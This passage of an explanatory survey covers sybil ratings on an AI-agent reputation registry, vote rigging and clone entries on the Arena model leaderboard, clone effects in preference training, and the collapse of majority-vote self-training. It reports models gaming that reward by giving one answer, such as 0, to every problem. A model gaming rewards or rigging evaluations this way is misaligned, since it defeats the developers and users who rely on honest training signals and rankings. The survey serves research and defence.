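Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still submit several perfect ratings. Xiong and colleagues calculated how many it would take to raise an agent's average to 90. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one, because most agents had so few ratings. On Base, one rating costs $0.0027, while the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments, 259 times as much. The study did not measure whether customers consider the score, so it is unknown how much of this income depends on it.

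### Following the money to find linked reviewers

Every new account needs some cryptocurrency to pay its first fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, then to the one that first funded that account, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source, on one blockchain or across several, as likely sybils.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
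|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents that keep any rating once those are removed | 84.2% | 22.1% | **13.2%** |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Accounts funded from the same source aren't necessarily controlled by one person. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding from automated contracts, which many unrelated people may use. But a currency exchange can pay its customers from an ordinary account, and a company may set up accounts for its users, so strangers could still look like a group. The method can also miss sybils, because a careful attacker could fund each account from a different source.

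The reviewers' behaviour strengthens the case. The largest groups worked through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores under the same labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent up to 1,181 times. This strongly suggests automation but doesn't establish an intention to deceive, since an honest service that checks whether agents are online would also produce repetitive ratings.

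The effect on scores is mixed too. For Ethereum agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged reviewers' ratings raised the average by a median of 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by 9, and on Base they made almost no difference. Some of these groups may have been attacking rivals, or may not have been trying to change anyone's score.

Most of the ratings have little evidence to support them, whoever submitted them. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% came with neither proof of payment nor a reference to a particular task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever paid anyone by the method that agents there normally use.

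### Which reputation scores can resist sybils

ERC-8004's average is a symmetric score. Such a score depends only on the pattern of ratings, so it stays the same if the participants are relabelled (Traupman). Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric score can be safe from sybils.

An attacker can create enough fake accounts to copy the whole network, including its members' ratings of one another. One of the fake accounts then has the same position in the copy as the most respected member has in the original. A symmetric rule scores accounts only by their position in the network, so it must give both the same score.

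A score can avoid this result by starting from particular people. If a buyer counts only ratings from reviewers they trust, and perhaps from others whom those reviewers trust, an attacker gains nothing by copying the network unless someone in the real network trusts a copy. ERC-8004 allows this, but the buyer has to know whom to trust. Bittensor's consensus avoids the result by relying on stake, which an attacker cannot copy, although they can copy accounts and ratings for almost nothing.

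Protection against sybils can also conflict with protection against collusion. Tang and Zhang (2023), in *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks*, studied payments to people who pass a question along a chain until someone answers it. One person might pose as several links in the chain to collect several rewards, or several people might pose as one link to get a larger reward. Tang and Zhang proved that no rule that pays everyone in a chain of three or more can prevent both.

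Suppose one link would earn P, and three links in its place would earn a, b and c. To stop three people from posing as one, the rule must satisfy

P ≤ a + b + c

To stop one person from posing as two, P must be at least the combined reward of two links. By the same logic, the first of those two links must earn at least a + b, since its owner could also split it, and the second must earn at least b + c. Together these give

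P ≥ a + 2b + c

Both conditions can hold only if b is zero or less, so the middle person gets nothing for passing on the question.

The result could apply to AI agents that pass a task from one to another and share the fee. It doesn't cover reputation scores in general or stake-based schemes like the wagering pool.

### Repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing ERC-8004's average with a median or trimmed mean and limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. As with LIBOR, this would stop a single absurd number from deciding the result, but a large number of false ratings could still decide it. Even for the agent with 1,552 ratings, 1,553 false ones would be enough to control the median. They would cost about $4 at Base's prices, plus a little more to set up the accounts.

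They also suggest accepting ratings only from reviewers who can show a real payment or completed task. This would work better against smears than against self-praise. Someone who wanted to smear a competitor would have to become its customer, but an owner could pay their own agent from a second account and get the money back. If a marketplace kept 5% of each payment, a fake $10 purchase would cost the owner 50 cents.

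They also propose making influence more expensive as it grows. A reviewer might put up a deposit and lose it if the rating turned out to be false, or a rating might count in proportion to the reviewer's spending. Deposits require somebody to decide which ratings are false, a problem that UMA's voters have not solved. Weighting by spending, like Bittensor's weighting by stake, favors the richest reviewers, who may not be the best judges.

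*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits how much money an agent can attract with a false reputation. Trust is a spending limit that one agent extends to another. A payment can go ahead only if the unused limits along one or more chains of agents from the buyer to the seller are enough to cover it. The system restores the amount used if the buyer is satisfied and permanently removes it if not.

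For example, suppose honest agents have extended only two limits of $10 each to anyone in a group of sybils. The sybils can trust one another for thousands of dollars and create as many accounts as they like, but every payment from an honest buyer to a sybil must pass through one of those two links, so honest buyers together can't have more than $20 at risk at once. In tests with up to 10,000 simulated sybils, potential losses stayed within the corresponding limit, and approving an ordinary payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21.

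Attackers could also pose as buyers and leave false complaints to use up the limits between honest agents. To do so, they must first buy from an honest seller and leave positive feedback. The damage they can then cause is at most a fixed multiple of what they have paid honest sellers.

The system needs some honest, trusted agents to start with, so it is not fully open. A new seller, honest or not, can pay one of them for an initial limit. A swindler could also earn trust by providing good service for a while and then cheat up to the limit. Generous starting limits may make the guaranteed maximum loss large, but strict ones may make it hard for honest newcomers to find customers.

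## Arena: ranking AI models by public votes

Reviewers on ERC-8004 used different scales, so an average of their ratings meant little. Arena, a website that ranks AI models, avoids this problem by asking people to compare two answers instead of rating each one. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names.

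Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a high rank is valuable because consumers, investors and AI companies treat it as credible evidence of quality. A model's rank depends on how the other models perform, and a developer can enter several models, so the developer can choose some of the models its best one is compared with.

### From votes to scores

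Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a score, and the gap between two scores determines how often one should beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them, and a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. A computer finds the scores that would have made the actual votes most likely.

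The leading models have similar scores. In early 2026, according to Hays and colleagues, the first-ranked model had a win rate of only 58% against the twentieth. By the formula, that is a gap of about 56 points, or 3 per place, so a small error in a score can move a model several places. Arena publishes the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, but it also gives every model a single rank, with no ties.

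A vote can change the rank of a model that wasn't in the comparison. Suppose voters have compared model A with model B 100 times and model C with B 100 times, but have never compared A with C. A won 60 of its comparisons and C won 59, so A scores about 70 points more than B, and C about 63 more. If two more voters then prefer B to A, A's lead over B falls to about 62 points and C moves into first place, although neither voter saw an answer from C. On the real site, voters have compared most pairs directly, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

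### False votes

In January 2025, two research teams reported that they had simulated vote rigging using about 1.7 million past votes, without interfering with the real site. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), who worked with Arena's developers on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that anonymity offers little protection because they could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer.

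| Change in rank | False votes needed | Votes the model already had |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 20,071 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 47,703 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 2,443 |

Rigging the ranking takes more work than these figures suggest, because Arena chooses the two models largely at random and a rigger has to submit many prompts before the target model appears. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took about 206,000 prompts.

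Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a rigger doesn't have to wait for the model they want to promote to appear, because votes between other models also affect its rank. By voting in every matchup, they improved models' ranks with only hundreds of votes. In one simulation, a small Microsoft model rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one.

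Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for suspicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. After the researchers reported the weakness, Arena began adding reCAPTCHA tests and user logins, which make each false vote or extra account more expensive. Arena knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking at the time.

Huang and colleagues also tried to identify riggers by comparing each user's votes with the usual pattern. This caught careless riggers but not those who imitated ordinary voters. Adding random errors to the published scores made the imitators easier to catch but made the ranking less accurate. A rich attacker could still hire many real people to vote, so these defences can only make rigging more expensive.

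### Private testing

A developer can also gain when every vote is honest. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and see the scores privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) traced 27 such models to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

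Every score contains some luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. A developer that tests many variants and publishes the best will therefore tend to publish a lucky one. If a model's opponents are about equally good, the typical error in its score is roughly

error ≈ 347 / √(number of votes)

or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average.

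Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They secretly entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points more than a single entry, although a summary elsewhere in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants.

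Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies' scores was within the normal margin of error. That is correct, since chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But because scores vary by chance, publishing the best of several gives a model an advantage.

Arena also objected that the original version of the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differed. Arena's own simulation, which used identical models, found an advantage of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the rough estimate above. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena adds that choosing a variant that really is better is not a distortion, because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model. Most of the simulated 50 points probably came from real differences between variants. Still, even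 11 points would move a model up nearly four places, given how closely scores were spaced in early 2026.

If the test votes still count after the release, adding 2,000 new votes to the original 3,000 would reduce the advantage from 11 points to 6.6. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove it completely.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every test score and set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena has done neither. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release.

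The two sides also disagree about who had access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspected that Arena had told only some developers about the option. Arena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may test variants if there is capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

Private tests also give developers examples of what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a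 language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

Meta's public Llama 4 entry caused a separate dispute. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer that wants a model's score listed before release must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

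### Entering copies of the same model

Hays and colleagues studied a method that needs no private testing. A developer can publicly enter several clones (identical or nearly identical copies of one model). Each copy receives its own votes, so their scores differ by chance, and the developer benefits from whichever ranks highest. They call this the "lottery ticket" effect. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. In the prize lottery described earlier, a second account gave a forecaster the same kind of advantage.

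A clone also gives rivals another opponent. They win fewer contests if it is strong and more if it is weak, which changes everyone's scores and can help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes. The extra chance of winning then outweighs it, provided the model could realistically come first on a board that matters to its developer and the developer isn't already certain to win there.

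To measure the gains, they took Arena's boards from 1 January 2026 and generated artificial votes, treating the published scores as the models' true quality. On the Expert, Multiturn and Coding boards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, adding one clone raised some models by about eight places on average. The biggest gains went to models with many close rivals. Gains were much smaller on the main Text board, which had more votes per pair. The very best and very worst models gained little on any board.

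More votes therefore make clones less useful. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since May 2026 the site has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons between two models. The new votes were biased toward models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. Arena now estimates this bias and removes it from the scores.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

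Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, under which each developer submits a ranking of its own models. If a model scores more than one that its developer ranked above it, the rule cuts its score:

corrected score = lowest score among the model and all those its developer ranked above it

Suppose two clones should both score 1,200, but by chance one scores 1,210 and the other 1,190. Without the rule, the developer's best score is 1,210. With the rule, the developer keeps the 1,210 only if it ranked that clone first, and otherwise both clones get 1,190. The developer can't know in advance which clone will be lucky, so its best score averages 1,200, the same as with one model.

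The machine-learning conference ICML has tried a similar idea in which authors rank their own papers. Its method in effect averages the scores that contradict the authors' ranking, which would not deter clones. In the example, the developer's best score would be 1,210 half the time and 1,200 the other half, so the second clone would still add 5 points on average.

With enough models and votes per pair, the rule guarantees that a developer can gain almost nothing by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. This holds whatever rankings the developers submit. If the rankings are correct, the rule also never increases the largest error in the scores. In the simulations, the average gain from cloning fell to about zero, although a few models still rose by up to two places. The overall ranking became more accurate, even when developers made moderate mistakes in ranking their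 own models.

The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes how people vote, that every pair of models receives the same number of votes, and that developers enter all their models at once. The last assumption is a serious limitation for Arena, where new models arrive every week. A developer could enter clones one at a time, ranking each above the earlier ones, until one got a high score by luck.

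Developers may also have a reason to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open one, but only the open one could win a leaderboard, the one for open models. If the company honestly ranks the closed model first, an unlucky low score for that model will pull down the open model's score. Applying the rule separately on each leaderboard solves this for developers that enter each model once, but two models may then appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards. Another version of the rule ignores a developer's ranking of two models whenever the votes clearly separate them, so a mistaken ranking does no lasting harm.

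Arena's changelog lists no such rule between late April and October 2026.

### Ranking methods that ignore clones

Clones can distort a ranking even with unlimited votes if no single score per model can describe voters' preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, so each wins half its contests. If someone enters a clone of A, C has two opponents that it usually beats, so its overall win rate rises to 53%, while B's falls to 47%. When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks models by overall win rate, so C comes first. C's developer could therefore gain by entering a copy of a rival's model, if it had access to one.

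Nash averaging, a method from game theory, is not affected by this. It uses a game in which two players each choose a model, and the player with the better model wins. A model's rating is its expected result against the best mixture of choices. In the example, the best mixture uses A, B and C a third of the time each. After a clone of A enters, the two copies share A's third, and all the ratings stay equal.

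*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared how efficiently several methods find the right ranking from limited data. Elo, the chess rating system that Arena originally used, was consistently reliable despite its known theoretical flaws. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer method designed to put a model first if it beats every other one head to head, did about as well as Elo on artificial data and better on results from Atari-playing programs.

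A ranking method that is immune to exact clones would still be subject to the lottery-ticket effect, because two clones with different luck no longer have identical results. You-Rank-We-Rank deals with luck but assumes one score per model is enough, so it does not solve the problem of clones.

### Near-duplicate answers in training data

Developers also use the Bradley–Terry formula to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward function to their choices. This function gives each answer a score, and training steers the model towards answers with high scores. Here the competitors are answers, and near-duplicate answers act as clones.

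In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that adding a near-duplicate can substantially change the rewards under the standard method, even if the comparisons reflect people's preferences perfectly. As in the example of A, B and C, this happens because an answer's reward depends on its average win rate, and duplicates give some opponents extra weight. The problem arises when people disagree about what makes a good answer.

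The researchers demonstrated the problem with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. In the original set, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions focused on art had the highest average reward.

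Their repair gives less weight to answers that resemble others. It treats each possible answer as a point in a space where similar answers are close together, and weights each answer in the data by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. In one illustration, three answers are at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of that answer raises the pair's combined weight only to 0.42. With this weighting, the rewards in the Paris experiment stayed roughly the same when the duplicates were present.

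The weighting doesn't resolve disagreement between people. Procaccia and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover people's average reward from such comparisons, even with only two people, two answers and unlimited data.

The Paris experiment used one prompt and an artificially divided set of answers, and nobody has measured how often near-duplicates distort real training. The theory also assumes that people compare every pair of answers many times, whereas in practice they may see each answer only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest first grouping similar answers so that each group has enough comparisons, but the groups could still be near-duplicates of one another.

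## Training a language model on its own majority answer

Developers can sometimes train a model without using people's choices. When a maths problem has a known answer, a program can check the model's final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. When nobody knows the answer, some researchers treat the model's most common answer as the correct one. Both methods compare several answers from the same model, but in the second those answers also determine what counts as right.

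### Subtracting the group's average

A popular training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model answer each question several times. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the formula for how strongly training encourages each answer, known as its advantage:

advantage = (own reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

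If three of five answers are right, the average reward is 0.6. Subtracting this average gives each right answer 0.4 and each wrong one −0.6 before the division, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

In the forecasting contests, an agent paid against an average could gain by making the others worse. The subtraction in GRPO doesn't create that incentive. Suppose first that the baseline, b, is the average reward of the other answers. Poor answers from the rest of the group then raise the advantage of the remaining answer by the same amount whether it is right or wrong. Training cannot make every possible answer more likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1. On average, therefore, the baseline has no effect on the update:

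expected effect of the baseline = b × total change in the probabilities of all answers = b × 0

GRPO's average includes the answer itself. With G answers in the group,

own reward − average of all G = (G − 1)/G × (own reward − average of the others)

Including the answer in the average therefore shrinks the expected update without changing its direction, as including an agent's own score did in the wagering pool. Dividing by the standard deviation weights some questions more than others, but it doesn't reverse the direction when rewards are right-or-wrong. Subtracting the average makes the updates less noisy.

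### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), train a model on questions without known answers:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one.
3. Each response with that answer earns 1, and every other response earns 0.
4. GRPO updates the model using 32 of the responses.
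5. When the question comes up again, the updated model holds a new vote.

Training a language model on its own majority answer is like paying graders for matching one another, except that one model casts all the votes and each update changes all its future votes. In both cases, giving the same answer every time earns the maximum reward, even if the answer has nothing to do with the question.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model responds five times.

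| Chance that each response is right | Chance that the majority is right | Chance that a right response earns the reward | Chance that a wrong response earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | **68%** | 82% | 52% |
| 40% | **32%** | 52% | 82% |

Right responses earn more reward on average in the first case, and wrong ones do in the second. Training therefore tends to strengthen the answer the model already gives most often. A larger vote makes this more certain. With 65 responses, the majority would be right about 95% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second.

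Subtracting the average doesn't cause this either. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) calculated that with two possible answers and three responses, the subtraction shrinks the expected update to exactly two thirds of its original size. With or without the subtraction, the update favours the answer the model leans towards.

*JURY-RL* (2026) points out that GRPO's division by the standard deviation penalizes dissenting responses more heavily as they become rarer. If 20 of 32 responses agree, each of the other 12 has an advantage of −1.29. If 31 agree, the remaining response has an advantage of −5.57, while each of the 31 has only 0.18. A correct answer that has become rare therefore receives a heavy penalty whenever it appears. Once all the responses agree, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning from that question.

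### Early gains

Majority-vote training nevertheless produced large improvements. Zuo and colleagues tested it on AIME 2024 (a difficult American school competition), MATH-500 (500 maths problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They trained each model on the test questions themselves, without the answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% to 40.2% | 46.7% to 83.4% | 29.1% to 27.7% |
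| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% to 24.0% | 55.8% to 83.2% | 33.2% to 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% to 10.0% | 48.6% to 63.7% | 30.8% to 34.1% |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test also improved its results on the others, so it had learned more than the answers to that test. Some of the gain may have little to do with voting, because Qwen models can improve even when their rewards are unrelated to correctness. That explanation is less convincing for Llama, which improved less but still gained 15 points on MATH-500.

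More surprisingly, the trained model did better than the original model's majority votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) notes that the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on only 66.4% of MATH-500, while single answers after training were right on 83.4%.

Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, attribute part of this to differences among the wrong answers. Suppose two of ten responses are right, three share one wrong answer, and the other five are all wrong in different ways. The vote wrongly rewards the three and wrongly denies a reward to the two, but it correctly denies one to the other five. If all eight wrong responses had agreed, all ten rewards would have been wrong.

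### Collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. For two of the sets, majority-vote training matched the best results of training with true answers.

On the third and largest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 updates, then fell sharply while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Training with true answers continued to improve the model past that point. A similar collapse occurred on one of the other sets after more than two passes through the problems.

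Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority-vote rewards by answering 0 to every maths problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure on science questions in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, improved for a while and then collapsed after 500 updates, as its responses converged towards a single output that maximised their agreement. Only the maths-specialised models in that comparison benefited from majority-vote training.

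None of this requires the model to know how the reward works or to plan to exploit it. Each update makes rewarded answers more likely, and a model that gives the same answer every time always matches the majority, so it always gets the reward.

### Why one answer spreads to every question

The two-answer example explains why a model becomes more certain about each question, but not why it would give the same answer to all of them. The number of questions seems to matter. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards of this kind remain useful on small sets of problems. According to Ding, their training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and consistently failed with 512 or more.

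Ding explains this with a simple model in which every question has two possible answers, plus and minus:

leaning on a question = part specific to that question + λ × part shared by all questions

The shared part stands for anything that moves all the answers together, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number. The constant λ measures how strongly the shared part affects each question.

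If half the questions lean towards plus and half towards minus, their effects on the shared part cancel. But the responses are random, so the shared part eventually tilts slightly towards plus. Training on the questions that already lean towards plus then pushes the shared part more strongly towards plus, and training on the rest pushes it less strongly towards minus, so the tilt grows. With three responses per question, this happens while the model gives each answer between 21% and 79% of the time. Once the model is more certain than that, the effect reverses and the tilt shrinks.

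The outcome depends on whether the questions settle before the tilt takes over. In a set of N questions, each specific part receives only 1/N of the training, while the shared part receives some from every question. A larger set therefore takes longer to settle and gives the tilt more time to grow. In simulations, collapse became likely when

λ² × N × G > about 2.6

where G is larger when the model starts out less certain. With λ at 0.1 and the model initially giving its preferred answer 62% of the time, the threshold was about 540 questions. Below it, accuracy stayed near its starting level of 80%. Above it, every question ended up with the same answer and accuracy fell to chance.

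Ding chose the value of λ, so the resemblance to the threshold for real language models isn't evidence for the theory. In a more informative experiment, a small neural network had to say whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. When Ding designed the network so that no shared tilt was possible, it never collapsed, and adding a shared tilt back made it collapse again. However, forecasts based on the untrained networks' properties were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

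Ding also tried a bonus for giving the two answers equally often across questions. This stopped the network from giving every question the same answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance. The network learned a balanced pattern of answers unrelated to the sums, much like the essay graders who went by the first word.

### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson and colleagues studied single updates and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Using responses from five models, they compared the update that majority votes would produce with the one that true answers would produce. After correcting for the random choice of questions, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error.

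Each update combines the results of many questions into a single change to the model. When an update combined 64 to 128 questions, a question's own result accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong majority answer therefore has little effect on the model's answer to that question, but many wrong majority answers can do harm if they push the model in the same direction. A hundred errors of equal size add up to a hundred times one error if they share a direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated. The useful parts of the updates share a direction, so they outgrow unrelated errors.

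To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted one model's true rewards. A score of 1 means the corrupted update points in the same direction as the true update, 0 means it is unrelated, and a negative score means it points away from the true update.

| Share of rewards reversed | Chosen at random | Chosen by the length of the response |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
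| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Scores slightly above 1 are due to measurement error.) Mistakes that followed a rule ruined the update, but the same number of random mistakes did no damage.

Majority-vote training also corrected some wrong majorities on problems outside the training set. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 updates, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new responses alone would have corrected by chance. But training on true answers raised the majority's accuracy on all of MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training raised it only to 77.2%.

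This is compatible with the collapses, because Wilson and colleagues studied only the first 20 updates, whereas Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak after hundreds. The gap is smaller when counted in questions, since each of the 20 updates used 256 questions and each update in the longer experiment used 16. In Ding's theory, the errors also start out random, with no shared direction, and the feedback then amplifies a small imbalance. Wilson and colleagues may have found an early sign of this, since the errors accumulated slightly faster over nine updates than unrelated errors would.

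Majority votes are most useful when training is short, the current model supplies the votes, and its mistakes differ from one question to the next. They are likely to fail when the model has the same misconception about many questions, or when training lasts long enough for a shared habit to spread. Using many questions in each update helps the errors cancel. But in Ding's model, a large total number of questions makes collapse more likely if training continues until every question has settled.

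### Limiting the model's influence on the vote

One fix is to take the votes from a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training then can't change its target, and answering 0 to everything earns a reward only where the frozen copy's majority answer is also 0. But the votes no longer improve as the model does. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced far less of the update that true answers would have produced. A slowly updated copy would improve along with the model, but it only delays the problem, because if the model keeps answering 0, the copy will eventually do so too.

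GRPO usually includes another safeguard, a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Shafayat and colleagues used a small penalty, but the model still collapsed, moving sharply away from the original. A larger penalty would also restrict useful learning. The researchers suggest stopping training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. This works well if such a set is available, but stopping early forgoes any improvement that longer training might bring.

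Several other methods try to stop a wrong early majority from reinforcing itself. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions, and uses votes to identify answers that are probably wrong. Strict conditions can make the accepted answers more or less accurate. In the earlier example, requiring at least four of the five responses to agree would make the training skip 58% of votes. The remaining majorities would be right 79% of the time where the model leans towards the right answer, up from 68%, but only 21% of the time where it leans towards the wrong one, down from 32%. A strict rule helps only if it skips the questions that the model would mostly have got wrong.

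Mehrish and Vascon's method considers how many responses give the same answer, how similar their reasoning is, and how confident the model was in writing them. If 8 responses are right and 24 share a wrong answer, the 8 can win on similarity alone only if their reasoning is about 3.3 times as similar. Higher confidence in the right answers lowers that requirement, but confidence in the wrong answer raises it. Across 42 combinations of models and tests, the method gained an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for a plain majority vote. Its advantage reached 7.5 points in some cases where the vote was uncertain.

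*Co-rewarding* (2025) asks each question in two wordings and rewards answers that agree across them. In its tests on three Qwen models, accuracy fell sharply under majority-vote training but stayed stable under this method. However, a model that answered 0 to both versions would still earn the full reward, so rephrasing makes collapse less likely but doesn't remove the reward for it.

A check from outside the model can remove that reward. In *JURY-RL*, the vote only selects a candidate answer, and a formal proof determines whether that answer earns the reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers before rewarding them. These methods work only on problems where such a check is possible, and the vote matters much less for those problems.

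Training a model on worked examples first can also help. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B learned little from majority votes until they trained it on worked examples that included the reasoning. Examples with only the final solution didn't have this effect. The gains were largest when the model had also been trained on a large amount of mathematical text beforehand.

### Agreement among different models

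Asking other models is another way to obtain a target that the model can't influence. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) compared three targets for training a small Qwen model on 6,000 school maths problems: the model's own majority answer, the consensus of three models from other developers, and the true answer. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and Liu trained it on up to two that matched the target answer.

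| Target | Gain on MATH-500, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Gain on MATH-500, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own majority | 1.5 points | 9.0 points |
| Consensus of other models | **4.5 points** | **8.5 points** |
| True answers | 5.5 points | 10.5 points |

Liu attributes the smaller model's results to the independence of the other models' errors. The correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for repeated samples from the same model and 0.47 for models from different developers. By the formula used for the prediction-market traders, four responses from the same model are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and four from different developers' models to about 1.7. Liu says the larger model gained no advantage from the others because its own majority answer was already reliable enough.

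The other models' ability may matter as much as their independence. At least two of the three had more than four times as many parameters as the smaller model in training, but they had no such advantage over the larger one. Liu also ran each version only once, and the 3-point difference for the smaller model is 15 problems. The experiment doesn't show whether consensus among different models would prevent a collapse during long training, because the model trained on one fixed selection of its solutions, without repeated votes.

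Different models can also share a mistake. On 6 of 198 GPQA questions, four models from different developers all gave the same answer, and it didn't match the official one. Two of these were grading errors, but on the other four the models were wrong. On one, all four gave an amount of energy per mole when the correct answer was per gram. Checking whether the models agreed would not have caught these mistakes, and training on their shared answers would teach the mistakes to the next model.

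## Language models scored by other language models

Language models that share a mistake will reinforce it if they vote on an answer or train on that answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) instead adapts peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. A model scores well if its answer helps a second model predict a third model's answer, so the method doesn't require knowing the right answer.

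### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

The models being scored are the *participants*. Another model, the *expert*, calculates the scores and may be much weaker than they are. In each round one participant is the source and another is the target. The expert estimates the probability of the target's exact answer twice, before and after reading the source's answer:

source's score = log(probability after) − log(probability before)

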